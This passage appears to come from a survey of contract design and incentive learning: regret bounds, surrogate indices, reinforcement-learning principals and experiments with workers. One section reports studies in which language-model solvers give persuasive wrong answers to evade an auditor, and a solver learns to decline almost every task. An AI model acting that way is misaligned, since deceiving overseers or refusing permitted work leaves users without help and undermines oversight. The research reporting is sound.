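Suppose an owner has two tasks worth 1 each, with separate quadratic costs, and 10,000 rounds, each a week's work by one of many maintainers. The best contract earns him 0.5 a round. He explores for 200 rounds, earning nothing on average, which loses him 100. If every noise term has a variance of 1 and he estimates each task's worth from its own rounds, his later rates are slightly wrong and lose him about 0.01 a round, or 98 over the remaining 9,800 rounds. His total loss is about 4% of the 5,000 he could have earned. Exploring for longer would reduce the loss from wrong rates but increase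 the loss from exploration.

Zuo proves that this regret grows in proportion to d√T, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret here is the squared distance between the rates offered and the best ones, which equals the lost payoff in this example. No algorithm can achieve slower growth in general, even if the principal knows that costs are quadratic.

The principal's regret is much lower when two further conditions hold. First, he has two measures of the same effort with independent errors, such as scores from two reviewers, so one score can serve as the instrument for the other. Second, agents differ enough in their talents that their mix of effort varies even under a fixed contract. After one trial round per task, the principal can then offer the contract that looks best on the data so far, and his regret grows only logarithmically with T.

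The improvement depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate in the single-task example improves only from 0.5 to about 0.67.

### When a small change in pay switches the action

Zuo's agent adjusts her effort gradually, so the principal earns nearly the best payoff with a rate that is nearly right. When the agent chooses between separate actions, a small error in the payment can reduce the principal's payoff sharply. In the software release example, the owner did best to pay 3 for an excellent release and nothing otherwise, which was just enough to get the maintainer to do a thorough job. If he offers 2.99, the maintainer switches to the quick job, and the owner's average earnings fall from 3.5 to about 2.5. He may therefore learn little about the best payment by trying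 nearby ones.

If the agent has only two actions, the principal can search for the point at which she switches between them. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli's *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) does this for a single unknown type of agent, using a form of binary search and then committing to a contract with a safety margin. In the release example, the principal would sensibly pay slightly more than 3, since overpaying by a cent costs at most a cent, while underpaying by a cent costs almost 1. The method's regret is of order √T. If an adversary can choose the agent's type each round, the best possible order is T^(2/3).

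In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) solve the general case, in which the principal sees only which of m outcomes occurs and may attach any payment between 0 and 1 to each. The best guarantee that holds for every possible set of agents is of order T^(m/(m+1)), again apart from logarithmic factors. For two outcomes this is T^(2/3), whereas the closest earlier method guaranteed only T^(4/5).

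With these exponents, the principal needs about 8 times as many rounds to halve the average loss per round when there are two outcomes, 16 times as many with three, and 2,048 times as many with ten. An owner who replaces a pass-or-fail review with a ten-point scale can write better contracts, but in the worst case he will take far longer to find one.

The exponent comes from balancing two losses. Only differences between payments affect the agent's choice, so the principal has m − 1 quantities to search over. A grid with spacing ε has about ε^(−(m−1)) points. A finer grid contains a contract closer to the best one, but leaves the principal fewer rounds to test each candidate.

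An ordinary grid of payments would not be enough, because the nearest grid point might induce a different action. Ai and colleagues use the fact that the agent's response can jump only in certain directions: when payments change, the outcomes whose pay has risen the most become, on balance, no less likely. They build the grid from the payments and the response together. Similarly, the height of a staircase jumps as one moves forward, but it changes gradually with distance measured along the carpet, up the risers as well as across the treads.

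Simpler contracts can be learned from much smaller samples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026) considers a principal who runs a pilot study and can calculate what he would have earned from the sampled agents had he paid them any fixed share of his reward. To come within ε of the best share with probability 1 − δ, he needs a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε², regardless of the number of actions or outcomes. His payoff can still jump as the share changes, as in the release example, where it goes from 2 to 3 when the maintainer's share reaches one half. But the expected reward from an agent's work never falls as her share rises, which is enough for the proof. The proven sample size is about 3 million agents for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which is impractical, though Høgsgaard did not try to reduce the constants.

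### Learning in a principal-agent MDP

Wu and colleagues' backward method finds the best contracts when the principal knows the probabilities. They also study how he can learn those probabilities. Their regret bounds depend on what he can pay for and what he already knows.

| Principal pays for | Principal knows the agent's costs | Agent plans several steps ahead | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | No | No | T^(1/2) |
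| Outcomes only | No | No | T^(2/3) |
| Outcomes only | Yes | No | T^(1/2) |
| Outcomes only | Yes | Yes | T^(1/2) |

The second row shows how much the principal loses because the action is hidden. To make one action attractive, he has to know how likely each outcome is under all the others, so he uses about T^(2/3) rounds to induce actions he doesn't want. This gives him the probabilities to within about T^(−1/3), and errors of that size over T rounds add up to a further loss of about T^(2/3). If he knows the agent's costs, he needs fewer rounds to locate the points at which she switches from one action to another.

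Unlike the exponents of Ai and colleagues, these do not worsen as the number of outcomes grows, because Wu and colleagues let the principal see the action after each step. He can learn from the action but cannot write it into the contract. They also assume that outcomes distinguish the actions well enough and, in the second row, that the principal starts with a contract for each action that induces it. In the last row, T counts episodes of several steps. One of their two methods for this case has a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps, but they have no efficient way to compute its contracts. The other can be computed efficiently, but its bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

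### Agents who mislead the learner

Even the far-sighted agent in that table plans only within one episode. She responds to the current contract as if the principal would learn nothing from her choice. This assumption is reasonable for one driver among thousands on a ride-hailing platform, but not for a company's only maintainer.

In the two-release example, a bonus of 1 for a success was just enough to make the maintainer work carefully. Suppose the owner does not know this and tries different bonuses over many releases. When he offers 1.1, she can deliberately do the minimum, which costs her 0.08 in expected profit. If he concludes that she needs 1.2 and pays that from the next release on, she gains 0.18 per release compared with a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, these gains are worth about 1.6 to her.

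*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) shows how a principal can learn from such an agent. In the model, the agent has private information that changes every round, reports it truthfully or not, and then takes a hidden action. She knows the principal's algorithm. To deter deception, the principal delays using new data, and meanwhile repeats an old policy or runs a dummy one. If the owner waits 50 releases before acting on new data, the future gain from the deception is worth less than 0.01 to the maintainer today, so she will no longer give up 0.08 for it.

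With such delays, the agent acts almost as if only the current round mattered, and the principal's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against what he could earn each round from an agent who considered only that round. The method depends on her being less patient than he is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the owner would have to wait more than 500 releases to remove the same temptation. Delay does not protect the principal against an agent who cares equally about all future rounds.

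### Benefits that arrive years later

All of these methods require the benefit to be measured soon after the work, but the benefit of upkeep may not appear for several years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets to estimate long-term effects early. One comes from an experiment, such as a three-month trial of a new contract, and has short-term measures but no long-term outcome. The other consists of older records with the same short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but no information on who received the treatment. Statisticians call the short-term measures surrogates, whether or not anyone is rewarded for them.

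The researcher uses the older records to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term measures and background characteristics. She then calculates this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compares its average in the treated and untreated groups. Suppose that, in the company's records, each extra ticket closed per week goes with 2 more customers still subscribed after three years. If the new contract raises the number of tickets closed by 5 a week, the estimated effect is 10 more customers still subscribed after three years.

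The estimate is correct under three assumptions.

- *Unconfoundedness*: after adjusting for background characteristics, who receives the treatment is as good as random.
- *Surrogacy*: once we know the short-term measures and background characteristics, knowing who received the treatment tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome.
- *Comparability*: the short-term measures predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

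Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the method came close to the effect on average employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. The index did not exist when the programme ran, so nobody could have targeted it.

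A contract that pays for the short-term measures puts the second and third assumptions at risk. If the maintainer closes more tickets by neglecting upkeep, the contract affects customers through a route that the ticket count misses, and surrogacy fails. If she splits each job into several entries, a closed ticket no longer means what it meant in the old records, and comparability fails. In either case, the index still gives 10 extra customers when there may be none. Randomising the trial doesn't prevent these failures, because it ensures only unconfoundedness. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which an index based on clicks would overstate the sales from a clickbait advertisement. Adding time spent on the website to the index would probably reduce the error. Similarly, they suggest using several tests to limit the harm from teaching to the test.

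Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications, so the owner cannot detect these failures from the two data sets alone. To detect them, he would need at least some cases in which he observes the treatment, the short-term measures and the long-term outcome together.

Online platforms have more experience with this problem than most employers. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought that changes with good short-term effects seldom have bad long-term ones, though they acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. The exceptions often involve quality. For example, Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. The group was more active after a month but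 less active after two years.

The experts also described how gaming makes an index unreliable. A team might find that activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60 days, then send users a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but for a reason that has little to do with whether people will stay.

Noise also biases a regression of long-term effects on short-term effects, even with many past experiments, because a group that happens to contain unusually active users will score high on both. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues list is to split each experiment in two at random, taking the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other. This works for the same reason that Zuo's second reviewer helps. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

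*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compares an index with the results of 200 Netflix tests after two months, a short time compared with the life of a codebase. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant gain by then. The index missed 35% of the changes that showed such a gain.

### Value that never enters the data

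None of these methods can recover a part of the goal that the principal never observes.

Suppose two companies have identical data. In both, upkeep has a noisy measure and adds 1 per unit of effort to revenue. In the second, upkeep also prevents harm to customers that nobody ever reports, which is worth another 1 per unit to the owner. Any learning algorithm will treat the two companies alike. With quadratic costs, Zuo's algorithm will settle on a rate of 0.5 in both, but the best rate in the second is 1. More data will only make the second owner more certain of 0.5. He gets 0.75 a round instead of 1, so his true loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even though the regret he calculates from his data becomes negligible per round.

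## Simulations: reinforcement learning as the designer of incentives

Learning methods with proven guarantees mostly cover a single agent and fairly simple choices. For larger problems, researchers often give up the guarantee and run simulations in which the principal and the agents are programs. These simulations use two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agents learn how best to respond to the current incentives. In the outer loop, the principal revises the incentives based on those responses.

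An early version, *M3RL* (Shu and Tian, 2018), had learning only at the outer level. It trained a manager to offer each worker a contract consisting of a goal and a bonus for reaching it, while the workers followed fixed rules. The manager sees what the workers do but not their skills or preferences, and a worker may accept a contract for a goal it cannot reach. In one game, the manager earns 3 for each resource a worker collects under contract and can pay a bonus of 1 or 2. The manager records how often each worker has finished each kind of goal at each bonus. Once trained, it could adapt to teams whose members or skills changed.

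### Revising contracts round by round

Ivanov and colleagues let both sides learn in their principal-agent MDP. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. The principal starts with any policy, such as never paying anything.
2. The agent finds her best action for every state and every contract she could receive there, assuming that the principal will keep to its current policy afterwards.
3. The principal finds its best contract for every state, given those responses.
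4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the contracts stop changing.

In step 2, the agent has to work out her response even to contracts that nobody is offering. Otherwise the principal could not predict what would happen if it changed the terms.

In the version of the two-release software example where a failed first release ends the project, the owner starts by offering no bonuses. The maintainer expects nothing from the second release, so she would need a bonus of 1 to work carefully on either release. The owner then offers 1 for each. In the next round, the maintainer expects a profit of 0.1 from the second release, which she gets only if the first succeeds. A bonus of 0.9 for the first release is now enough, so the owner lowers it to that amount, and after that nothing changes.

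If the steps are numbered from 0 to T, the algorithm reaches the subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. After the first round, the contracts for the last step are correct, because the agent has no later pay to consider. In the second round, she has correct expectations about the last step, so the contracts for the step before it become correct too. Each further round corrects the contracts for the next earlier step, although the algorithm updates every state in every round.

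Ivanov and colleagues also argue that each round brings all the principal's value estimates closer to their final values, but their proof wrongly treats a calculation that takes a maximum as linear. The T + 1 result does not depend on that argument, and it gives some protection against stopping early. After three rounds, for example, the last three steps are correct.

When the process has no last step, the algorithm can cycle forever. In one example, the principal earns 1.5 whenever the process moves from one state to the other. If the agent expects no later pay, a bonus of 1.25 is enough to make her work to leave the first state, so the principal offers it. But she sometimes leaves that state by luck, without effort, and collects the bonus anyway. The offer therefore makes the first state more attractive, and she now needs about 1.65 to work at leaving it. This is more than the 1.5 the principal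 earns from the move, so it withdraws the bonus and returns to its starting policy.

### Neural networks and a margin for error

Tables of values soon become too large, so Ivanov and colleagues use deep Q-learning, which replaces them with neural networks. The agent's network estimates the value of each action, excluding the immediate payment. The expected payment under any contract is easy to add, so one network covers all contracts. The principal's network estimates how much the principal would earn in total by inducing each action as cheaply as possible. A linear program, like the one in the backward method of Wu and colleagues, then finds the cheapest contract for the chosen action.

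That program uses the agent's value estimates, so the principal needs access to them during training. This is possible when the agent is a program the researchers control, but not when it is an employee or another company's software. Ivanov and colleagues therefore test the finished contracts separately, on agents whose estimates the principal cannot see.

A bonus that is even slightly too low can change the agent's action, so Ivanov and colleagues propose *nudging*, or paying slightly more than the estimates require. If each of the agent's values may be wrong by up to E, the contract should make the estimated value of the recommended action 2E higher than that of any other action, since one estimate may be too high and the other too low. With E = 0.02, the owner in the release example would offer a bonus of 1.05 instead of 1, which costs him an extra 0.045 per release on average. Nudging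 becomes expensive when the outcome depends only weakly on the action. If careful work raised the chance of success by only 0.1 instead of 0.8, the same margin would add 0.4 to the bonus.

The first experiments used three random game trees, with five training runs on each. Every choice in a tree led to one of two branches, and each tree had ten levels and 1,023 states. In each state, high effort produced the good outcome with probability 0.9 and low effort with probability 0.1, while the costs and rewards were random. The trees were small enough to calculate the best contracts exactly. Against an agent that responded perfectly, the learned contracts earned the principal within 1 to 2% of the optimum, even without nudging. They recommended the right action in only about 90% of states, which suggests that most of the mistakes were in states that were rarely reached or where the choice mattered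 little.

### Paying two agents to cooperate

The Coin Game is a harder test. A red and a blue agent move around a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps and collect red and blue coins. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. Their total reward would be highest if each collected only its own colour, but selfish agents take any coin they can reach.

Ivanov and colleagues add a principal whose goal is to maximise the agents' total reward, or welfare, while paying them as little as possible. The principal sees every action, so this experiment has no hidden actions. It recommends a move to each agent and pays those that follow it.

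With two agents, an incentive that makes cooperation worthwhile only when the other agent cooperates can still leave both defecting. Suppose each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator nothing. If the principal pays each agent 1 when both cooperate, neither gains by defecting alone. But an agent that expects the other to defect will still defect. The principal can remove this reason to defect by also promising 2 to a lone cooperator. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection whatever the other agent does, and if both cooperate, the principal does not have to pay the 2.

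In the Coin Game, the learned policy matched the welfare of fully cooperative agents during training, with payments just above 30 percent of total welfare. New agents then trained from scratch under the finished payment scheme. Welfare stayed close to its earlier level, and the new agents followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90 percent of states. A simpler scheme with the same budget paid a constant share of welfare and achieved much less, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

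On a 3 × 3 grid with 20 steps, the method failed at first. The new agents found ways to earn 5 to 10% more than they would by following the recommendations, and welfare was no higher than under the constant-share scheme. Training had covered only agents that always followed the principal's recommendations or always ignored them, and Ivanov and colleagues suspect that this shortcut caused the failure. Nudging the agents by raising the payments by 10% of welfare restored nearly optimal results. The method failed without this extra payment even though the smaller game was easier to learn, so its success on the larger grid does not show that the extra payment is unnecessary elsewhere.

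### Taxes, shares and recruits

The AI Economist project used a learning program to set taxes in a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade them and build houses. A contract that leaves each agent a share of what it produces works much like such a tax. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies such contracts in a modified version of that economy and in the Coin Game.

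In the simulation by Tłuczek and colleagues, two agents differ in skill. The principal cannot see this difference and must offer both the same share of what they produce. The principal and the agents all learn by trial and error, but the principal learns more slowly. If it learned faster than they did, it would cut their share to zero before they had learned to refuse bad contracts. The principal maximises its own profit minus a penalty for inequality, measured by the variance in wealth among all three parties. Tłuczek and colleagues compare this principal with a greedy one that maximises only its profit, and with a fixed rule that gives the agents two-thirds of what they produce.

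| Principal | Coin Game: total wealth | Coin Game: equality | Coin Game: poorest party | Economy: total wealth | Economy: equality | Economy: poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 0.85 | 17.7 |
| Fixed share | 45.5 | 0.95 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 0.92 | 38.3 |
| Learned, with penalty | 45.5 | 0.99 | 14.7 | 306.4 | 0.91 | 75.5 |

Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, so a value of 1 means that all three parties are equally rich. The greedy principal ruined the Coin Game for everyone, including itself. The penalty prevented this, but in that game the learned contracts produced no more wealth than the fixed rule and only divided it more evenly.

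In the economy, the learned contracts produced far more wealth with a penalty weight of 0.1, but this result is fragile. Results at that weight varied widely between the five training runs, and at a weight of 1 total wealth was 152, less than under the fixed rule. The penalty was meant to reduce the variance in wealth, but at a weight of 0.1 that variance was the highest of any principal tested and more than twice that under the fixed rule. The learned contracts did well on the AI Economist's measure, equality multiplied by productivity, because they raised production.

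*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning only for the agents. The principal searches for a good contract with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which contract to try next. This method suits problems where each trial takes a lot of computation, as it does here because all the agents must be retrained under each new contract.

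The test game, Clean-up, resembles the maintainer's job. Agents earn rewards by harvesting apples, but apples grow only if somebody keeps the river clean, and cleaning earns nothing. The principal can recruit up to five cleaners for a group of five harvesters and pay them from a tax on the harvest. Each search had 20 trials. The best contract had five cleaners and a tax of 4%. It raised the average harvester's return from 30.27 without recruits to 49.96, while the cleaners earned 0.28, just above their required minimum of zero. The contract adds five workers as well as a tax, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing the tax well.

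### Choosing rewards for a solver and an auditor

Two papers from 2026 apply the same idea to language models, with the reward in place of a payment. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a solver, which answers questions, together with an auditor, which decides whether to challenge the answers. These audits depend on the auditor's own rewards, whereas the owner sets the frequency of the random inspections of the maintainer's code.

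When the auditor also responds to incentives, a larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing without improving the answers, whereas a larger reward for the auditor does improve them. Suppose the solver gains 1 from giving a persuasive but wrong answer and loses 4 if the auditor catches it. The solver is then indifferent between correct and wrong answers when the auditor checks a quarter of them. Doubling the penalty lowers that fraction to an eighth but leaves the share of correct answers unchanged, because that share has to keep the auditor indifferent about checking. If the auditor loses 1 for each audit, gains 3 for catching a wrong answer and loses another 1 for flagging a correct one, it is indifferent when half the answers are correct. Raising the reward for a catch to 7 increases that share to three-quarters.

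Programs that learn gradually may never settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues vary the rewards during training. The principal chooses among eight sets of rewards with a bandit algorithm, which tries the options and increasingly favours those that have worked best. It judges each set by the outcomes, scoring a correct answer that the auditor accepts as 1, a caught error as 0.5, a refusal to answer as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and an undetected error as −1.

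In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion parameters, served as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. A separate set of tests was used to check whether the program was correct. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks on which the solver wrote a wrong program had fallen from 62% to 29%. That share stayed at about 60% under two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62% for a solver trained without an auditor. Each figure comes from a single training run.

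The share of wrong attempts is a poor measure by itself, because a model that declines every task makes no wrong attempts. In a separate experiment, a solver trained alone with a reward for declining learned to decline almost everything. On 400 new tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the model trained with changing rewards made wrong attempts on 57%, compared with 84% for one trained on a simple fixed reward. But the model trained with changing rewards also solved fewer tasks and declined many more, and it did worse than the original model by the principal's own table of values. It was right more often than the other models when it attempted a task, though declining the hardest tasks would also have this effect.

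### Exaggerating a reward

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which reward a principal should give a language model that must also stay close to its original behaviour. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other then responds. The principal chooses the reward r, and the model multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

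Suppose the original model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If β = 1 and the rewards equal the user's values, training raises the probability of the neutral answer to only 23%, and the user gets an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one raise that probability to 69% and the average value to 1.69, so the principal does better by exaggerating the user's preference than by passing it on accurately.

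Wang and colleagues limit rewards to between 0 and some maximum B, because excessive rewards can lead to reward hacking. They prove that the best reward is B for every response above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold is the average value the user ends up with. Making a response more likely takes probability away from all the others, so it helps exactly when the response is better than that average. The principal estimates the threshold for each prompt from a sample of the model's responses. In practice, they use a smoother version of this rule. The reward comes from a formula instead of trial and error, and it only affects which words the language model chooses as it writes, so the model's weights do not change.

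The tests used two language models and two sets of prompts, and compared the method with unmodified rewards and two simple ways of rescaling them. The method had the highest average score in all four combinations of model and prompts, though its gains over unmodified rewards were often small, such as from 3.23 to 3.33. The scores came from the same learned reward model that guided the responses. As a separate check, GPT-4 judged the method's responses at least as good as those of each alternative in 67% to 70% of comparisons on average. These figures count ties in the method's favour, so two equally good methods would each score 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties.

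The argument for exaggeration assumes that the reward model correctly measures what the user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues defend staying close to known behaviour as protection against a reward that may be wrong. In the two-answer example, rewards of 0 and 3 have the same effect as reducing β to a third of its value, so exaggeration also weakens that protection. If the reward model leaves out something the user values, exaggeration moves the trained model further towards responses that may lack it. The limit B reduces this risk but does not correct the reward.

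### The objectives behind the simulations

All of these studies supply the principal with an objective.

| Study | Who learns | What the principal observes | Objective supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and Tian | The manager | Workers' behaviour, but not their skills or preferences | Value of the goals reached, minus bonuses |
| Ivanov and colleagues, game trees | Principal and agent | States and outcomes, plus the agent's value estimates in training | The principal's full reward, minus payments |
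| Ivanov and colleagues, Coin Game | Principal and agents | States and all actions | The agents' total reward, with a small weight on payments |
| Tłuczek and colleagues | Principal and agents | The current state (in part, in the economy) and each agent's output | Profit, minus a penalty for inequality |
| Molina Concha and colleagues | The agents, while the principal searches | Returns after each training run | The group's total return |
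| Agarwal and colleagues | Solver, auditor and the program choosing rewards | Test results and the auditor's decisions | The table of values |
| Wang and colleagues | No change to the language model | Scores of sampled responses | The learned reward model's score |

In the games, this is the true objective, because nothing else has value to the principal. The simulations therefore test whether a program can find good incentives for a known goal, not what happens when the goal is only partly measured. This is still the case when some information is hidden from the principal. In the simulated economy, the principal cannot see how much money each agent holds when offering a contract, but its training reward still includes the inequality in the agents' wealth.

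The language model studies are closer to the surrogate problem, because neither objective covers everything a user might want. Tests can show that a program runs correctly but not that somebody could modify it in three years. Wang and colleagues also score some responses with a second reward model, which can reveal errors peculiar to the first but not the absence of something users value that both models leave out.

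Clean-up offers the best evidence that a designed contract can support a task that earns nothing by itself. The search selected payments for cleaning because a clean river increases the apple harvest, which the principal measures. The researchers had made this easier by giving the search options that included cleaners and a tax to pay them. If the dirty river also harmed a village downstream, outside the game, the same search would take only the lost apples into account. A researcher could test this by including harm to the village in the final score but not in the principal's objective.

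## Experiments and records: how people respond to partial measures

Researchers program simulated agents to pursue rewards, but people also act out of habit and care about fairness and the work itself. An experimenter in a laboratory can see exactly how people treat an unrewarded task, while researchers studying a factory or a school have to arrange a second measurement, preferably one that the workers do not expect to affect their pay.

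### Two tasks in the laboratory

*Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2025) tested the model in which a measure rewards the wrong mix of effort. An earlier version, *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (Nuno-Ledesma, 2020), gives the full design. The agents were 88 students at an American university. A computer played the principal, so fairness towards another person could not influence the students' choices. In each of 32 rounds, a student chose two numbers from 0 to 60 to represent effort on tasks A and B. A linear contract paid the student for measured performance, and effort had a cost. The principal's earnings depended on quality, which the contract left out.

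Half the students faced mild misalignment. A unit of their effort on task A was worth 9.7 to the principal and raised the measure by 3, while a unit on task B was worth 27 and raised it by 4. The angle between value and measure was 17°. The other half faced severe misalignment, with values of 8 and 58, effects on the measure of 10 and 2, and an angle of 71°. The squared-cosine formula implies that the best contract can achieve about 91% of the best possible surplus in the mild case and 11% in the severe one.

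The best rates were 5.47 for mild misalignment and 1.88 for severe. Each student played 16 rounds at the best rate for their own condition and 16 at the best rate for the other.

| Misalignment | Rate | Predicted effort (A, B) | Average effort (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5.47 (best) | 16.4, 21.9 | 17.3, 20.7 |
| Mild | 1.88 (too weak) | 5.7, 7.5 | 8.5, 10.0 |
| Severe | 1.88 (best) | 18.8, 3.8 | 19.2, 5.4 |
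| Severe | 5.47 (too strong) | 54.7, 10.9 | 50.2, 13.3 |

The students divided their effort according to the measure. In the severe condition, they put more than three times as much effort into A as into B, although B was worth seven times as much. The stronger rate raised effort on both tasks in that condition but reduced the principal's profit by about 430 points a round. In the mild condition, the weak rate reduced profit by about 89 points, compared with the 161 the model predicts. Nuño-Ledesma suggests that weak incentives may be common in practice partly because they reduce profit by less than the theory implies.

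Mistakes could also explain the smaller loss. Students could only choose efforts between 0 and 60, so random errors would raise the average when the best choice was near 0 and lower it when the best choice was near 60. The averages fit this pattern, since all four predictions below 11 were too low and the one prediction above 50 was too high. The students' earnings also suggest large errors. At the best rate under mild misalignment, they were losing about 87 points a round halfway through the block, although a student who chose the average efforts every time would have roughly broken even. The theory therefore predicted the group's average well but individual choices much less well.

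### When the principal can pay a voluntary bonus

A human principal can notice good work and choose to reward it. In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt (2004) had students in Munich play principal and agent. The agent chose efforts e₁ and e₂, each from 1 to 10, and the principal earned 10e₁e₂, so the principal did best when the agent worked hard on both tasks. The first ten units of effort across the two tasks cost the agent 5 each, and each further unit cost 10. Both players saw both efforts, but a contract could pay only for e₁.

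The principal could offer either a piece rate, with a fixed wage plus a payment for each unit of e₁, or a fixed wage with an announced bonus that he remained free to withhold. Players met a new anonymous partner in each of ten rounds, so they could not build a reputation.

If everybody were selfish, the bonus contract would fail because the principal would never pay the bonus. The agent would therefore make the minimum effort, and the principal would earn nothing. The best piece rate would induce efforts of 9 on one task and 1 on the other and earn the principal 40, still far below the largest possible joint surplus of 850.

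In fact, the principals offered the bonus contract in 267 of 330 cases, and it brought in more than three times as much profit.

| | Piece rate | Voluntary bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort on the task a contract can cover | 8.95 | About 6 |
| Average effort on the other task | 2.75 | About 6 |
| Average total effort | 11.70 | 12.05 |
| Principal's average profit | 67 | 237 |

Total effort was almost the same under both contracts, so nearly all of the difference in output came from how agents divided their effort between the tasks. Agents also earned more under the bonus contract. But about a quarter of those with a bonus contract did the minimum on both tasks, while a third put at least 9 into each. Agents who put in the maximum effort received an average bonus of more than 250, but 45 of the 175 agents whose total effort was at least 10 received no bonus.

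Fehr and Schmidt explain the results by assuming that some people dislike unequal payoffs. Suppose a person who is ahead loses β in satisfaction for each token of the gap. Giving away one token costs that person 1 but narrows the gap by 2, so a principal with β above ½ will pay until the payoffs are equal. For example, if such a principal has paid a wage of 150 and the agent has made the maximum effort, he has 850 tokens left and she has none after her costs, so he would pay her another 425.

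Generosity may have worked better as a bonus than as a wage because a bonus is paid after the work is done. Some principals combined a piece rate with a high fixed wage, hoping that the agent would return the favour on the second task. Once she has the wage, only a fair-minded agent has a reason to do that. The prospect of a bonus gives even a selfish agent a reason to work.

The principals chose their own contracts, so those who offered piece rates may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiment also let principals see the effort they could not contract for, so its results apply to an owner who can judge the state of the code but could not prove it in court. They do not apply to an owner who never looks at the code, because he cannot base a bonus on its state.

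### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran an experiment with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five factories in Fujian, China. Managers counted each worker's output but checked at most 5% of units for defects, and they did not record who had made the units they checked. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly examine every unit, and the workers did not know that an experiment was taking place.

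After a baseline period, each worker typically had one day with a bonus and one without, in random order. The bonus paid a fixed amount for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. In one session, the bonus added about 40% to a day's pay. For the day without a bonus, workers received a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Output rose by about 26% over the baseline with the bonus and by 9% with the letter alone. The average defect rate was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. After adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues found no increase in defects from the letter, so the workers could evidently speed up somewhat without making more mistakes. With the bonus, the defect rate was 72% higher than with the letter.

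That last percentage depends on how one treats hours without defects, which made up a quarter of the records. The researchers used logarithms, so they had to replace each zero with a tiny number. Without logarithms, the result has the same direction, but the averages rise by only a third between the letter and the bonus.

The bonus may still have been worthwhile. If each unit can have only one defect, the averages imply that a worker who made 100 units with 1.2 defects under the letter made about 116 with 1.9 defects under the bonus. The factory would gain more than 20 good units for each additional defective one, not counting the cost of the bonus itself. Hong and colleagues likewise report that output rose even after subtracting defects. Whether the owner gains depends on the cost of a defect, which may be much higher for an alarm than for a wall clock.

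Most of the response came from factories that normally paid an hourly wage, where the bonus raised output by 29 percentage points more than the letter did and nearly doubled the defect rate. In factories that already paid by the piece, the extra output was less than 4 percentage points and the change in defects was not statistically significant. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) therefore claim a significant loss of quality only for workers on hourly pay.

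The researchers suggest that pieceworkers were already working nearly as fast as they could, so the bonus could do little to speed them up. The comparison between hourly workers and pieceworkers is less reliable than the one between bonus and letter, because the firms chose their own pay systems, three paying by the hour and two by the piece. The firms also made different products.

Earlier field studies had mostly found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues attribute this to workers knowing that someone could observe quality. In a previous experiment at one of the same factories, where managers could observe quality, a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. They also cite an experiment in which an economics journal paid its referees for prompt reports. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the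 authors became slightly shorter. An owner might therefore protect upkeep somewhat by looking at the code regularly, even if he never bases pay on what he finds.

### Teachers in Kenya and India

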